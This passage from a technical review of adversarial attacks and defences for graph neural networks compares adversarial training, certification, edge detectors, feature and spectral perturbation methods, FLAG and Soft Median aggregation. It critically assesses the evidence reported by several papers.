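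The tables for these four graphs also omit results for a plain network that ignores the edges. Edge flips cannot lower its accuracy, so without its score it is hard to tell how much of the 70.1% depends on the graph. This comparison is more important with self-training because the pseudo-labels come from a GNN, and a network that learns to predict them from features alone could pick up some of what the GNN learned from the edges.

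### Graphs that link different classes

In a citation network, linked papers usually belong to the same class. Graphs in which linked nodes mostly belong to different classes are called heterophilic. A GCN often does badly on them even without an attack, because averaging a node with its neighbours makes the classes harder to tell apart. In GPRGNN, $\gamma_1$ can be negative, so that a neighbour's class counts as evidence against the node belonging to that class.

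Gosch and colleagues tested this on a synthetic graph with two classes, in which a link between the classes is about four times as likely as one within a class, and on Squirrel, a standard heterophilic test graph. The table gives accuracy under LR-BCD:

| Graph | Model | No attack | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | GCN, normal training | 62.0 | 51.5 | 45.1 |
| Synthetic | GPRGNN, normal training | 86.5 | 67.3 | 59.6 |
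| Synthetic | GPRGNN, adversarial training | 85.5 | 72.1 | 67.0 |
| Squirrel | GCN, normal training | 42.0 | 20.1 | 15.8 |
| Squirrel | GPRGNN, normal training | 40.0 | 29.8 | 28.4 |
| Squirrel | GPRGNN, adversarial training | 37.8 | 34.1 | 33.8 |

On the synthetic graph, most of the advantage over the GCN comes from the model, and adversarial training adds another 7.4 points at the larger budget. The trained model still loses 18.5 points to the attack, far more than on Citeseer, plausibly because the synthetic features overlap heavily between classes and a model needs the edges to classify the nodes well. On Squirrel, the trained model loses only 4 points under attack but starts 4.2 points below the GCN.

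### arXiv

The sampled attack made adversarial training feasible on arXiv, but the improvement there was small. Gosch and colleagues tightened the per-node limit to a quarter of a node's links and trained with a budget of 5%. They used no self-training, because every node in arXiv's training set already has a label. These are the accuracies under LR-BCD:

| Budget | GPRGNN, normal | GPRGNN, adversarial | APPNP, normal | APPNP, adversarial |
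|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 70.9 | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| 1% | 63.9 | 64.4 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| 2% | 60.7 | 61.1 | 58.3 | 60.4 |
| 5% | 54.6 | 55.9 | 52.4 | 56.5 |
| 10% | 52.3 | 53.5 | 48.4 | 54.0 |

Adversarial training raises GPRGNN's accuracy under attack by 0.4 to 1.3 points and lowers its clean accuracy by 1.0 point. Under PR-BCD, however, it makes GPRGNN slightly less accurate. At a budget of 10%, accuracy is 48.4% after adversarial training with LR-BCD, compared with 50.3% after normal training. APPNP gains much more and overtakes GPRGNN at the two larger budgets, even though APPNP's filter is fixed.

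In the main part of their paper, Gosch and colleagues describe the result more favourably. They report that an attacker needs twice as many flips to push a GPRGNN's accuracy below that of a network that ignores the edges if the GPRGNN was trained adversarially with a budget of 10% rather than normally. The gain in accuracy can still be small, because accuracy falls slowly at large attack budgets. Doubling the attack budget from 5% to 10% lowers the normally trained GPRGNN's accuracy by only 2.3 points, so a gain of about a point can correspond to a large difference in flips.

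Gosch and colleagues suspect that the structure of arXiv explains why a fixed filter does better at large budgets. They note that an attack with a budget of only 1% or 2% is already very effective on this graph. Another possible reason is that the training attack is weak. In 20 rounds, it can try every possible edge on Cora ML but only a tiny share of those on arXiv. Determining which explanation is right would require training on arXiv against a much stronger attack.

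### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

A better attack could lower all these accuracies, so Gosch and colleagues also computed certificates with randomised smoothing, taking the majority vote over 100,000 random copies of the graph. They made each copy by deleting existing edges with probability 0.6 and adding absent edges with probability 0.01.

The guarantee works because an attacked graph and a clean one often produce the same random copies. Suppose the attacker adds one edge. That edge is absent from 99% of the copies of the clean graph and from 60% of the copies of the attacked one. If a class wins a share $p$ of the votes on the clean graph, it must therefore keep at least

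$$\frac{0.60}{0.99}\, p \approx 0.61\,p$$

on the attacked graph, whichever edge the attacker chose. It keeps its majority if this is more than half, which requires $p$ to be above about 0.83. Similar calculations give about 0.96 for five deleted edges and 0.99 for three added ones. Because the vote shares come from a random sample, the guarantee has a confidence level, here 95%.

A node counts towards certified accuracy if the vote is correct and no attack of the stated size can change it. These are the results for Citeseer in percent:

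| Model | Training attack | Correct votes, no attack | Certified, 3 added edges | Certified, 5 deleted edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | None | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| GCN | LR-BCD | 35.3 | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Soft Median | None | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| GPRGNN | None | 56.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 72.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 71.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

The GCN's low scores partly reflect how severe the random changes are. They add each absent edge with probability 0.01, which gives each node in Citeseer about 21 false links on average, and each node keeps only about 1.4 real ones. This noise alone lowers the GCN's accuracy from 72.0% to 38.3%.

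A model can do well on such copies by giving the edges little weight, and a network that ignored the edges would get the same score in all three columns. The GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD comes close to this, with certified accuracy within 0.5 points of its accuracy without an attack. The certificates prove that the smoothed model is robust, but they don't show that it still makes good use of the graph. They also cover only Citeseer, Cora and Cora ML, each with fewer than 3,000 nodes.

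### Training on graphs with more energy

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, kept the inductive setting but changed how training produces altered graphs. They define subspace energy as the sum of the adjacency matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ within a chosen range of ranks. Each singular value measures how strongly one of the matrix's underlying patterns contributes to it. On Cora and Citeseer, this energy rose steadily as LR-BCD flipped more edges.

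For example, if four nodes are joined in two separate pairs, all four singular values are 1 and their total is 4. Adding an edge between the pairs makes a chain with singular values 1.62, 1.62, 0.62 and 0.62, which raises the total to 4.47.

The method, AT-GSE, adds the energy to the quantity that the inner step maximises:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\tilde{A} \in \mathcal{B}(A)} \Big\{ L(\theta, \tilde{A}) + c\,\mathrm{GSE}(\tilde{A}) \Big\},$$

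where $L$ is the loss of the GNN and $c$ sets the weight of the energy. In each round of the attack, the algorithm moves the matrix along the gradient of the loss, splits it into singular values and patterns, adds a constant $\alpha$ to the singular values in the chosen range, and discards the smallest ones. The theory suggests keeping $\alpha$ below $\sqrt{\Delta/n}$ for a budget of $\Delta$ flips and $n$ nodes, which is about 0.32 for 271 flips on Cora.

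The result is a matrix of fractional weights between potentially every pair of nodes, and the published algorithm has no step to bring it back within the budget. The model therefore trains on a graph that an attacker could not build. Liu and colleagues use approximations to speed up the decomposition, but the largest of their seven graphs, PubMed, has only 19,717 nodes.

They report large gains on Citeseer without self-training:

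| Model | Training | No attack | LR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | Normal | 70.9 | 56.0 |
| APPNP | LR-BCD | 72.0 | 57.8 |
| APPNP | AT-GSE | 74.0 | 65.2 |
| GPRGNN | Normal | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| GPRGNN | AT-GSE | 72.9 | 67.9 |

The comparison for GPRGNN is doubtful because the baseline is weak. Gosch and colleagues also trained GPRGNN normally and without self-training, and its accuracy without an attack was 74.2%, 14.6 points higher than here. The results for APPNP are more convincing because its clean accuracy is about as expected. Three of the clean accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.00 over ten runs. Ten separately trained models are very unlikely to have such similar accuracies, so the reported spread may mainly reflect the randomness of the attack.

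Liu and colleagues also tested under PR-BCD, and AT-GSE again beat the rival models, but those models had been trained with LR-BCD. Gosch and colleagues had found that training with the same attack used in testing improved GPRGNN by 3.4 points, so the mismatch may explain part of AT-GSE's lead.

### Detecting the attacker's edges instead

Li and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the problem of changed labels. A defender can delete a false edge because it is a separate object, unlike an altered pixel, which blends into the image. Their defence, GOOD-AT, therefore uses attacks to train a detector and leaves the GNN unchanged.

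GOOD-AT first trains a GCN on the clean graph. It then runs the PGD attack several times and trains one detector on each altered graph, using the attacker's edges as examples of false edges and the original edges as examples of genuine ones. Each detector is a small network that receives the GCN's output and the raw features for both ends of an edge. At test time, GOOD-AT deletes an edge if any of its detectors (up to 20) classifies it as false, and the original GCN classifies the nodes using the remaining graph.

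Deleting an edge whenever a single detector flags it catches more false edges but also removes more genuine ones. If each of 20 detectors wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine edges, independently of the others, GOOD-AT would delete about 18% of them. The detectors' errors presumably overlap a good deal, since clean accuracy on Cora stayed at about 85%. The detectors also cannot restore an edge the attacker has deleted.

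In an inductive test with 10% of the nodes held back, GOOD-AT did better than the other defences. With a PGD budget of 10%, it classified 76.0% of test nodes correctly on Cora and 69.2% on Citeseer, compared with 59.3% and 49.8% for a GCN. The next-best defence reached 70.3% on Cora and 62.3% on Citeseer. Li and colleagues did not include the adversarially trained GPRGNN in this test, and they did not adapt the attack to the detectors.

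They did try adaptive attacks in the transductive setting. One runs PGD as usual but discards every flip that a detector would catch. The other adds a penalty for suspicious edges to the attack loss. With a budget of 15% on Cora, the accuracies were:

| Model | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | PGD | 66.4% |
| GOOD-AT | PGD | 81.6% |
| GOOD-AT | PGD, discarding flips that the detectors catch | 76.5% |
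| GOOD-AT | PGD, with a penalty for suspicious edges | 78.6% |

An edge that passes the detectors reaches an ordinary GCN. The detectors force the attacker to use less damaging edges, so the GCN's accuracy falls to 76.5% instead of 66.4%. Li and colleagues hypothesise a general trade-off in which the most harmful edges are also the easiest to recognise.

Stronger adaptive attacks probably exist. The one that discards flips uses the detectors only after its search is over, so it spends most of the search on edges it cannot use. The one with the penalty uses them throughout and should therefore be stronger, yet it did less damage, which suggests that Li and colleagues had not found its best settings. How much difference adapting makes is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, GOOD-AT with 20 detectors has 76.8% accuracy on Cora under ordinary PGD at the same budget, almost the same as the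 76.5% under the adaptive attack.

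## Perturbing features, hidden layers or the spectrum instead of edges

Several methods of adversarial training for GNNs perturb the node features, the hidden features inside the GNN, or a compressed form of the adjacency matrix instead of the edges. These values can change by small amounts, so the gradient methods developed for images work on them directly. Perturbing them also avoids a search over edges, which takes memory quadratic in the number of nodes. PubMed has 500 features per node, so a perturbation of all its features takes up 39 MB, about a fortieth of the memory needed to store a value for every pair of nodes.

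However, an attacker who flips edges is not limited to small changes, and several of the papers that introduced these methods did not test against edge flips.

### Feature perturbations that do not interfere

The simplest of these methods adapts virtual adversarial training, an older technique for ordinary classifiers. It looks for the small change $r$ to an input $x$ that alters the prediction $p$ the most,

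$$r = \arg\max_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big),$$

and trains the model to predict nearly the same with and without it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. The formula contains no label, so the method can also use unlabelled nodes. The gradient is zero at $r=0$, where the divergence is lowest, so the search starts from a tiny random change and takes one gradient step from there.

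Deng, Dong and Zhu (2019), in *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, explain why this works less well on a GCN. The perturbation for one node alters the features of every node that its prediction depends on. If the program perturbs every node at once, the changes overlap. Suppose papers $u$ and $v$ both link to paper $w$. The worst change for $u$ might raise one of $w$'s features by 0.1, while the worst change for $v$ lowers it by 0.1. The two changes cancel out, so the model isn't trained against either of them.

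Deng and colleagues offer two remedies. The first perturbs about 100 randomly chosen nodes at a time, far enough apart that their neighbourhoods don't overlap. For a two-layer GCN, the shortest path between any two of them must contain at least four other nodes. The second searches for one perturbation of all the features together, using ten gradient steps to raise the average divergence while penalising large changes. Finding a perturbation this way takes about ten times as long as with the first method, which needs only one step.

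On Cora, a plain GCN classified 81.5% of test nodes correctly. Random noise on the features raised this to 82.3%, ordinary virtual adversarial training to 82.8%, and the two remedies to 83.4% and 83.6%. Random noise alone provided more than a third of the total gain. Deng and colleagues also found that their own feature perturbations changed the trained models' predictions less, but they didn't test edge flips.

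### Pushing linked nodes apart

The graph adversarial training of Feng and colleagues compares a node's prediction with those of its neighbours. For each node $i$ with neighbours $\mathcal{N}_i$, it looks for the change

$$r_i = \arg\max_{\|r_i\| \le \epsilon} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i + r_i)\,\|\,p(x_j)\big),$$

and adds the resulting divergences to the training loss. The inner step pushes the predictions of linked nodes apart, and the outer step pulls them back together. Most linked papers share a class, so breaking their agreement is a likely way to cause an error.

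The method takes a single gradient step, which adds one backward pass and one forward pass to each update. To save time, it compares each node with only one to three sampled neighbours. Feng and colleagues avoided edge attacks because those available in 2019 would have produced a separate altered graph for every node, which would have taken too much memory.

Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.4% on Citeseer and from 81.4% to 82.5% on Cora. On the largest graph, a knowledge graph called NELL with 65,755 nodes, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 62.3%, and adding virtual adversarial training raised it to 64.7%.

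The only robustness test used feature perturbations of the kind seen in training, with a length of 0.01. These lowered the GCN's accuracy by 21.1% of its clean value on Citeseer and 6.6% on Cora, compared with 4.1% and 1.6% for the adversarially trained model.

This may not help against edge flips. Training rewards similar predictions for linked nodes, which is usually right for genuine citations. But when an attacker links papers from different classes, the model should still predict different classes for them. Training includes no such links, so the model does not learn to do this.

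### The first hidden layer

The hidden features of a GCN, $H = \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A}XW^{(0)})$, combine each node's features with those of its neighbours. *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks* (Jin and Zhang, 2019) therefore perturbs $H$, so that one small change can stand in for a change to either the features or the edges. The idea comes from text classifiers, which represent discrete words as continuous vectors.

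Their penalty measures how far the worst perturbation $\zeta$ can move the scores in the second layer:

$$R = \max_{\|\zeta_i\| \le \epsilon} \big\|\hat{A}(H+\zeta)W^{(1)} - \hat{A}HW^{(1)}\big\|^2 = \max_{\|\zeta_i\| \le \epsilon} \big\|\hat{A}\,\zeta\, W^{(1)}\big\|^2,$$

where $\zeta_i$ is the change at node $i$. Since $H$ cancels out, the worst perturbation does not depend on the features or the labels. It can even be found without a search. No entry of $\hat{A}$ is negative, so the changes reinforce one another most when every node receives the same one, in the direction that $W^{(1)}$ stretches the most. This gives

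$$R = \epsilon^2\, \|\hat{A}\mathbf{1}\|^2\, \sigma_{\max}\big(W^{(1)}\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which $W^{(1)}$ stretches any vector.

For a given graph, everything in the penalty except $\sigma_{\max}$ is constant, so the penalty discourages large weights in the last layer. Halving $W^{(1)}$ cuts the penalty to a quarter but, as noted earlier, doesn't change any predictions. The penalty may still change predictions by shrinking some directions more than others, but the formula gives little reason to expect protection against edge flips.

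Jin and Zhang find $\zeta$ with an inner loop of gradient steps, which raises the time per training round on Cora from 0.3 to 0.7 seconds on an eight-core processor. Accuracy rises by about one point on Cora and Citeseer and falls slightly on PubMed.

Unlike the two feature-based papers, Jin and Zhang's paper tested edge flips. They attacked 100 test nodes at a time with Nettack on four citation networks, and report that the attack succeeded less often against their model than against a plain GCN. On Cora, this held for budgets from 1 to 10 changes. A later comparison using the same kind of attack found almost no benefit.

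### A low-rank version of the graph

That comparison comes from the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues, which introduced spectral adversarial training. The method starts from the patterns of scores that $\hat{A}$ only rescales, its eigenvectors, and their scaling factors, the eigenvalues. It keeps the $r$ patterns with the largest eigenvalues and rebuilds an approximate graph from them:

$$\hat{A} \approx U \Lambda U^\top,$$

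where the columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors and $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues. Li and colleagues keep 30 patterns on Cora and Citeseer and 150 on PubMed, where $U$ takes up about 12 MB.

Unlike edges, the entries of $U$ and $\Lambda$ can change by small amounts. In each round, the program takes one gradient step that raises the loss by changing $U$ and another that raises it by changing $\Lambda$. It then adds the loss under each change to the ordinary training loss. This adds two forward passes and one backward pass per update, and training on the three smaller graphs took only slightly longer than with random edge dropping. The largest graph was PubMed.

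An edge flip does change the eigenvalues, but very little. If a flip changes $\hat{A}$ by a matrix $D$, the eigenvalue of pattern $u_k$ changes by about $u_k^\top D\, u_k$. Suppose that a pattern is spread evenly over the 2,485 nodes in Li and colleagues' version of Cora, and that an attacker adds a link with weight 0.25. The eigenvalue then changes by

$$\frac{2 \times 0.25}{2{,}485} \approx 0.0002.$$

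In training, by contrast, the change to the eigenvalues has a total length of 0.1. A single false edge mostly affects the patterns that the method discards and barely changes the broad ones. The low-rank approximation could therefore protect the model without adversarial training.

### How much protection carries over to edges

Li and colleagues ran all these methods against the same edge attacks. They chose 1,000 test nodes at random and let the attacker flip as many of a target's own links as the target had. The attacks were evasion attacks in the transductive setting. The table shows the percentage of targets still classified correctly on Cora and PubMed:

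| What training perturbs | Cora, Nettack | Cora, PGD | PubMed, Nettack | PubMed, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain GCN) | 5.3 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Edges, dropped at random | 6.5 | 10.2 | 4.2 | 10.0 |
| Edges, flipped by PGD | 10.1 | 45.2 | 8.6 | 62.3 |
| Features, by batch virtual adversarial training | 12.3 | 23.6 | 9.6 | 15.7 |
| Features, by graph and virtual adversarial training | 10.4 | 20.7 | 9.3 | 16.3 |
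| First hidden layer | 6.7 | 18.8 | 4.4 | 14.7 |
| Nothing, but with the low-rank graph | 66.5 | 56.1 | 77.0 | 69.6 |
| Spectrum of the low-rank graph | 69.5 | 69.6 | 82.0 | 75.8 |

Perturbing features during training gives some protection against edge attacks. On Cora, it roughly triples accuracy under PGD, but the model still misclassifies more than three quarters of the targets. Under Nettack, the best result is 12.3%. Perturbing the hidden layer adds at most 1.4 points under Nettack on these two graphs, and on Citeseer the model does slightly worse than a plain GCN.

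Training against PGD edge flips gives much better protection against PGD but almost none against Nettack, where batch virtual adversarial training does slightly better. So perturbing edges in training is not enough if the attacker chooses edges differently.

Spectral adversarial training scores far higher than the other methods, mostly because of the low-rank graph. On Cora, training against changes to the spectrum adds only 3 points under Nettack but 13.5 under PGD. It also recovers much of the clean accuracy lost to the low-rank approximation, raising it from 78.3% to 84.7%, compared with 86.6% for a plain GCN.

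These high scores would probably fall under a better attack. Both attacks computed their flips on an ordinary GCN, without the low-rank step, although Li and colleagues call PGD adaptive. The adaptive attack by Mujkanovic and colleagues broke SVD-GCN, which also relies on a low-rank graph.

### Why small changes do not cover an edge

The averaging example shows why so little carries over. Suppose training has made the model safe against any change of up to 0.1 in each score. Such changes can lower the average only from 1 to 0.9, while one link to a node that scores $-4$ lowers it to $-0.25$.

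Training with larger perturbations doesn't solve the problem. To match the effect of the new link, the perturbations would have to be large enough to lower every score by 1.25, and training would then require every node's average to stay positive after such a fall. Nodes with an average of 1 cannot meet that requirement, even if nobody attacks them. These methods allow a small change everywhere, so raising the limit enough to cover an edge attack, which makes a large change in one place, would allow large changes everywhere.

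Real features show the same difference in scale. Suppose a paper in Cora contains 20 of the listed words, and the program scales its features to add up to 1. Each of the 20 features is 0.05, and the feature vector has a length of 0.22. A false link from the target to this paper, with weight 0.25, adds a quarter of that vector to the target's sum, a change of length 0.056. The perturbations in Feng and colleagues' robustness test had a length of 0.01, and in their experiments a larger perturbation limit during training lowered accuracy.

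A GCN also uses each edge in every layer. In a two-layer model, a false link brings in the new neighbour's raw features in the first layer and its hidden features in the second, whereas a feature perturbation enters only at the input.

The partial transfer under PGD is still plausible, because a model that resists small feature changes can't rely too heavily on any one word. This also reduces the influence of a misleading neighbour that contains that word.

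### Perturbing more than one layer

A perturbation added at every layer comes closer to what an edge flip does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, propose this under the name PerturbEmbedding. They argue that changing edges, features or weights always amounts to changing the hidden features. For an edge change $\Delta_A$,

$$(A + \Delta_A)XW = AXW + \Delta_A XW,$$

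so the flip has the same effect on this layer as adding $\Delta_A XW$ to its output.

The equation is correct, but it doesn't mean that small hidden perturbations cover edge flips. The term $\Delta_A XW$ contains the new neighbour's full hidden features, and a tightly bounded perturbation cannot be that large. The later layers would also need matching perturbations. Like Jin and Zhang, Yang and colleagues perturb only the first layer in their experiments with GCN and GAT. They perturb every hidden layer only in LINKX, which processes the features and the edges in separate networks before combining them.

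PerturbEmbedding uses a second network, the generator, to produce perturbations from the hidden features, so it doesn't need several gradient steps for each one. Training alternates between updating the generator to raise the loss and updating the GNN to lower it. A simpler version adds random noise instead.

Random noise does about as well as adversarial perturbation on clean graphs. Yang and colleagues compared the two in 21 combinations of model and dataset, and random noise did better in 11. If noise helps as much as adversarial perturbation, most of the gain in clean accuracy probably comes from varied training data rather than resistance to attack.

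Yang and colleagues did test edge changes. They report that perturbation during training improved robustness when they added random edges amounting to up to 30% of the graph, and when they attacked Cora, Citeseer and Chameleon using PGD and Metattack, a poisoning attack, with a 5% budget. However, they describe no attack designed against the perturbed models.

### Adapting a pretrained model

All these methods train a GNN from scratch. Zhang, Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting*, start from a GNN pretrained on two million unlabelled molecules. They freeze its weights and train only a classifier and a small module before each layer. The module computes a vector, called a prompt, from each node's current features and adds it to those features. The trainable part is 2.6% of the model's size.

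The inner step here does flip edges. It takes ten gradient steps that change the features and a table of possible edge flips together, then draws whole flips at random, much as in the PGD attack of Xu and colleagues. The outer step updates only the prompts and the classifier, so there are fewer weights to adjust, but each attack step still needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole frozen GNN.

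A dense table of flips takes little memory here because the molecules have only about 19 to 34 atoms on average. On a single large graph, the method's quadratic memory use would be a problem again.

The task is to predict properties of whole molecules, such as toxicity. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%. When the attacker's flips amounted to 40% of the bonds, adversarial prompting averaged 72.4% over seven datasets, compared with 65.1% for the best rival and 64.4% for ordinary fine-tuning of all weights. When the attacker could also change features, adversarial prompting scored 68.9% and the best rival 58.5%.

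The test molecules were new to the model, so memorisation can't explain these results. But the tests used the same kinds of attack as training, and none of the rival methods had been trained against any attack.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that suitable prompts could cancel any feature or edge change exactly. A feature change needs a prompt only at the input, while an edge change needs one at every layer. But the proof assumes that the prompts already match the attack. In practice, the first module takes only a node's own features as input, so it cannot detect whether one of the node's links has been removed.

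### FLAG, one backward pass for two purposes

Of the methods that perturb features, FLAG is the one that its authors tested on the largest graph. Kong, Li and colleagues, in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* (2022), designed it to raise accuracy on clean graphs. For each update of the weights $\theta$, it does the following:

1. Draw a random change $\delta$, with each entry between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and add it to the node features $X$.
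2. Run the GNN on $X + \delta$ and compute the loss $L$.
3. Run one backward pass, which gives the gradient of $L$ for both $\theta$ and $\delta$.
4. Add the gradient for $\theta$, divided by $M$, to a running total $g$.
5. Move every entry of $\delta$ by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been $M$ passes, then update the weights once: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau g$, where $\tau$ is the learning rate.

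Kong and colleagues use $M = 3$. They don't project $\delta$ back within a limit, but each step moves its entries by only $\alpha$, so no entry of a perturbation the model trains on can exceed $3\alpha$.

One backward pass is enough because the two gradients share most of their computation. Let $S = \hat{A}(X+\delta)W^{(0)}$ be the result of the first layer of a GCN before ReLU, and let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $S$. Then

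$$\nabla_{W^{(0)}} L = \big(\hat{A}(X+\delta)\big)^\top G \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla_\delta L = \hat{A}\,G\,\big(W^{(0)}\big)^\top.$$

Most of the computation is in $G$, which requires backpropagating through all the later layers. Ordinary training already computes $G$, so the gradient for $\delta$ takes only a few more multiplications.

Take a model with one weight, $w = 1$, and one node with feature $x = 1$. Its score is $w(x + \delta)$, a positive score means class 1, and the node belongs to class 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a random start of 0.05, the three passes are:

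| Pass | $\delta$ | Score | Gradient for $\delta$ | Gradient for $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | −0.259 | −0.272 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.279 | −0.265 |
| 3 | −0.15 | 0.85 | −0.299 | −0.255 |

The gradient for $\delta$ is negative, so lowering $\delta$ raises the loss, and each pass makes the input slightly harder. The average gradient for $w$ is $-0.264$, so the update raises $w$.

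Standard adversarial training with three attack steps would need four passes and would train only on the last perturbation. FLAG trains on all three, from mild to severe. An earlier image method, "free" adversarial training, also uses each backward pass for both the perturbation and the weights, but it updates the weights after every pass, so each perturbation comes from slightly outdated weights. FLAG avoids this mismatch by updating the weights only after the last pass.

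FLAG also needs less memory than virtual adversarial training because it handles one perturbed version of the computation at a time. Virtual adversarial training keeps a clean and a perturbed version at once, which takes at least twice the memory of normal training, according to Kong and colleagues.

These are percentage accuracies on clean test nodes. GraphSAGE is a GNN that can train on sampled neighbours, and DeeperGCN is a GNN with many more layers than usual.

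| Graph | Model | Normal training | FLAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GraphSAGE | 78.70 | 79.36 |
| Products | GAT | 79.45 | 81.76 |
| Products | DeeperGCN | 80.98 | 81.93 |
| arXiv | GCN | 71.74 | 72.04 |
| arXiv | GraphSAGE | 71.49 | 72.19 |
| arXiv | GAT | 73.65 | 73.71 |
| arXiv | DeeperGCN | 71.92 | 72.14 |

FLAG's gains range from 0.06 to 2.31 points, and the largest are on Products, the biggest graph, with 2.4 million nodes. But FLAG lowered the scores of GCN and GraphSAGE by about one point on a graph of proteins that has no node features of its own. It also lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy on Products by 0.37 points when training used clusters of nodes.

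Three passes per update roughly triple the computation needed for training, so Kong and colleagues also tried FLAG with fewer training rounds. On Products, 100 rounds of normal training for GAT took 88 minutes on one GPU, and the shortened FLAG took 91 minutes. The shortened version reached 80.64% accuracy, which gave about half of the improvement from full-length FLAG.

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on images, but FLAG raises it on graphs. Kong and colleagues suggest that this is because node features often record only whether a word is present. On Cora, a one-step feature attack during training helped a GCN, but hurt it once they added enough random noise to make the features continuous. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation. The benefit doesn't depend on edges, because FLAG also raised the accuracy of a network that ignores them, from 61.06% to 62.41%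 on Products.

The paper reports no accuracy under attack, on features or edges, despite the word "adversarial" in its full name (Free Large-scale Adversarial Augmentation on Graphs). Its results show that perturbing the features of a graph with 2.4 million nodes takes little extra computation, but they provide no evidence that the resulting model can withstand even one false edge.

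## Defending graphs with millions of nodes

In 2021, Geisler and colleagues could have used their sampled attacks for adversarial training, but they left this to future work because it would slow training too much. Gosch and colleagues later applied the idea to graphs up to the size of the arXiv dataset. The Products dataset has 2.4 million nodes and about 53 times as many edges as arXiv. FLAG trains on Products, but it perturbs only the node features.

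The time needed to train against edge flips on Products can be roughly estimated from arXiv, where Gosch and colleagues needed about 10 seconds per round with a block of a million pairs. If the time grows in proportion to the number of edges, including those in the block, a round on Products would take nearly five minutes and 3,000 rounds about ten days. With the same block, each node would also have only about 16 possible neighbours over the 20 attack steps before an update, compared with 236 on arXiv. Matching the 236 would require a block of about 14 million pairs, and training would take about 12 days, on a graph where a three-layer GCN already fills most of the memory of a 32 GB processor. Training on arXiv raised accuracy under attack by 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the budget, so it is hard to say whether such a run would be worthwhile.

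Some defences avoid the search for harmful edges. Lee and Park train their purifier on random edge changes with a fairly large budget, rather than on the worst changes an attack can find. Geisler and colleagues instead change how a GNN combines information from a node's neighbours.

### A median in place of a sum

A GCN adds up the hidden features of a node and its neighbours, so one extreme neighbour can dominate the result. The Soft Median gives less weight to inputs that lie far from the others. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the hidden features of the node and its neighbours, each a list of $d$ numbers. The method takes the median of each feature separately, which gives a central point $\bar{x}$, and then computes

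$$s_v = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_v - \bar{x}\| / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}{\sum_u \exp\left(-\|x_u - \bar{x}\| / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_v s_v\, x_v.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weights fall with distance. When $T$ is near zero, only the input closest to $\bar{x}$ counts. When $T$ is very high, all inputs count equally and the result is the plain average.

In the averaging example, three scores of $+1$ are joined by a planted score of $-4$. The median of the four scores is 1, so the planted neighbour is 5 away from it and the others are 0 away. At a temperature of 2, the planted neighbour has a weight of $e^{-2.5} = 0.08$ before normalisation, compared with 1 for each of the others, and the output is

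$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 - 4 \times 0.08}{3.08} = 0.87.$$

The plain average was $-0.25$. The last column of the table shows the lowest output that an attacker could cause with any single planted score:

| Temperature | Weight of the $-4$ neighbour | Output | Lowest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 10.9% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 16.8% | 0.16 | −0.10 |
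| Plain average | 25% | −0.25 | No limit |

A more extreme score always does more damage to a plain average, but the most damaging score against the Soft Median in this example lies about $1.1\,T$ from the median, because the weight of a score beyond that point falls faster than its distance grows. An attacker who knows the temperature would therefore look for moderately unusual neighbours.

Geisler and colleagues chose the temperature by trying several values. On small graphs, 0.2 or 0.5 usually worked best, and the best value rose with graph size. The defence may therefore be closer to an ordinary average on the graphs where adversarial training is hardest, although the effect of a given temperature also depends on the scale of the hidden features.

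When edges have weights, the Soft Median uses a weighted median, multiplies each $s_v$ by the weight of its edge, and rescales the results to keep the total weight unchanged. The computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of neighbours. The Soft Medoid, an older defence from the same group, computes the distance between every pair of neighbours. For a node with 10,000 neighbours, that is about 50 million distances, compared with 10,000 for the Soft Median.

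### What a breakdown point of 0.5 means

The breakdown point is the smallest share of the inputs that somebody must control to push the output arbitrarily far. For an average of $n$ inputs it is $1/n$, since one extreme input is enough. Geisler and colleagues prove that for the Soft Median it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left\lfloor \frac{n+1}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

which approaches 0.5 as $n$ grows, the best possible value. As long as fewer than half of the inputs are false, each feature's median stays within the range of the genuine values. A false input far outside that range then has a weight that shrinks exponentially with its distance, so its contribution goes to zero. In the example with three genuine inputs, the attacker would have to plant three false neighbours to break the method in this sense.

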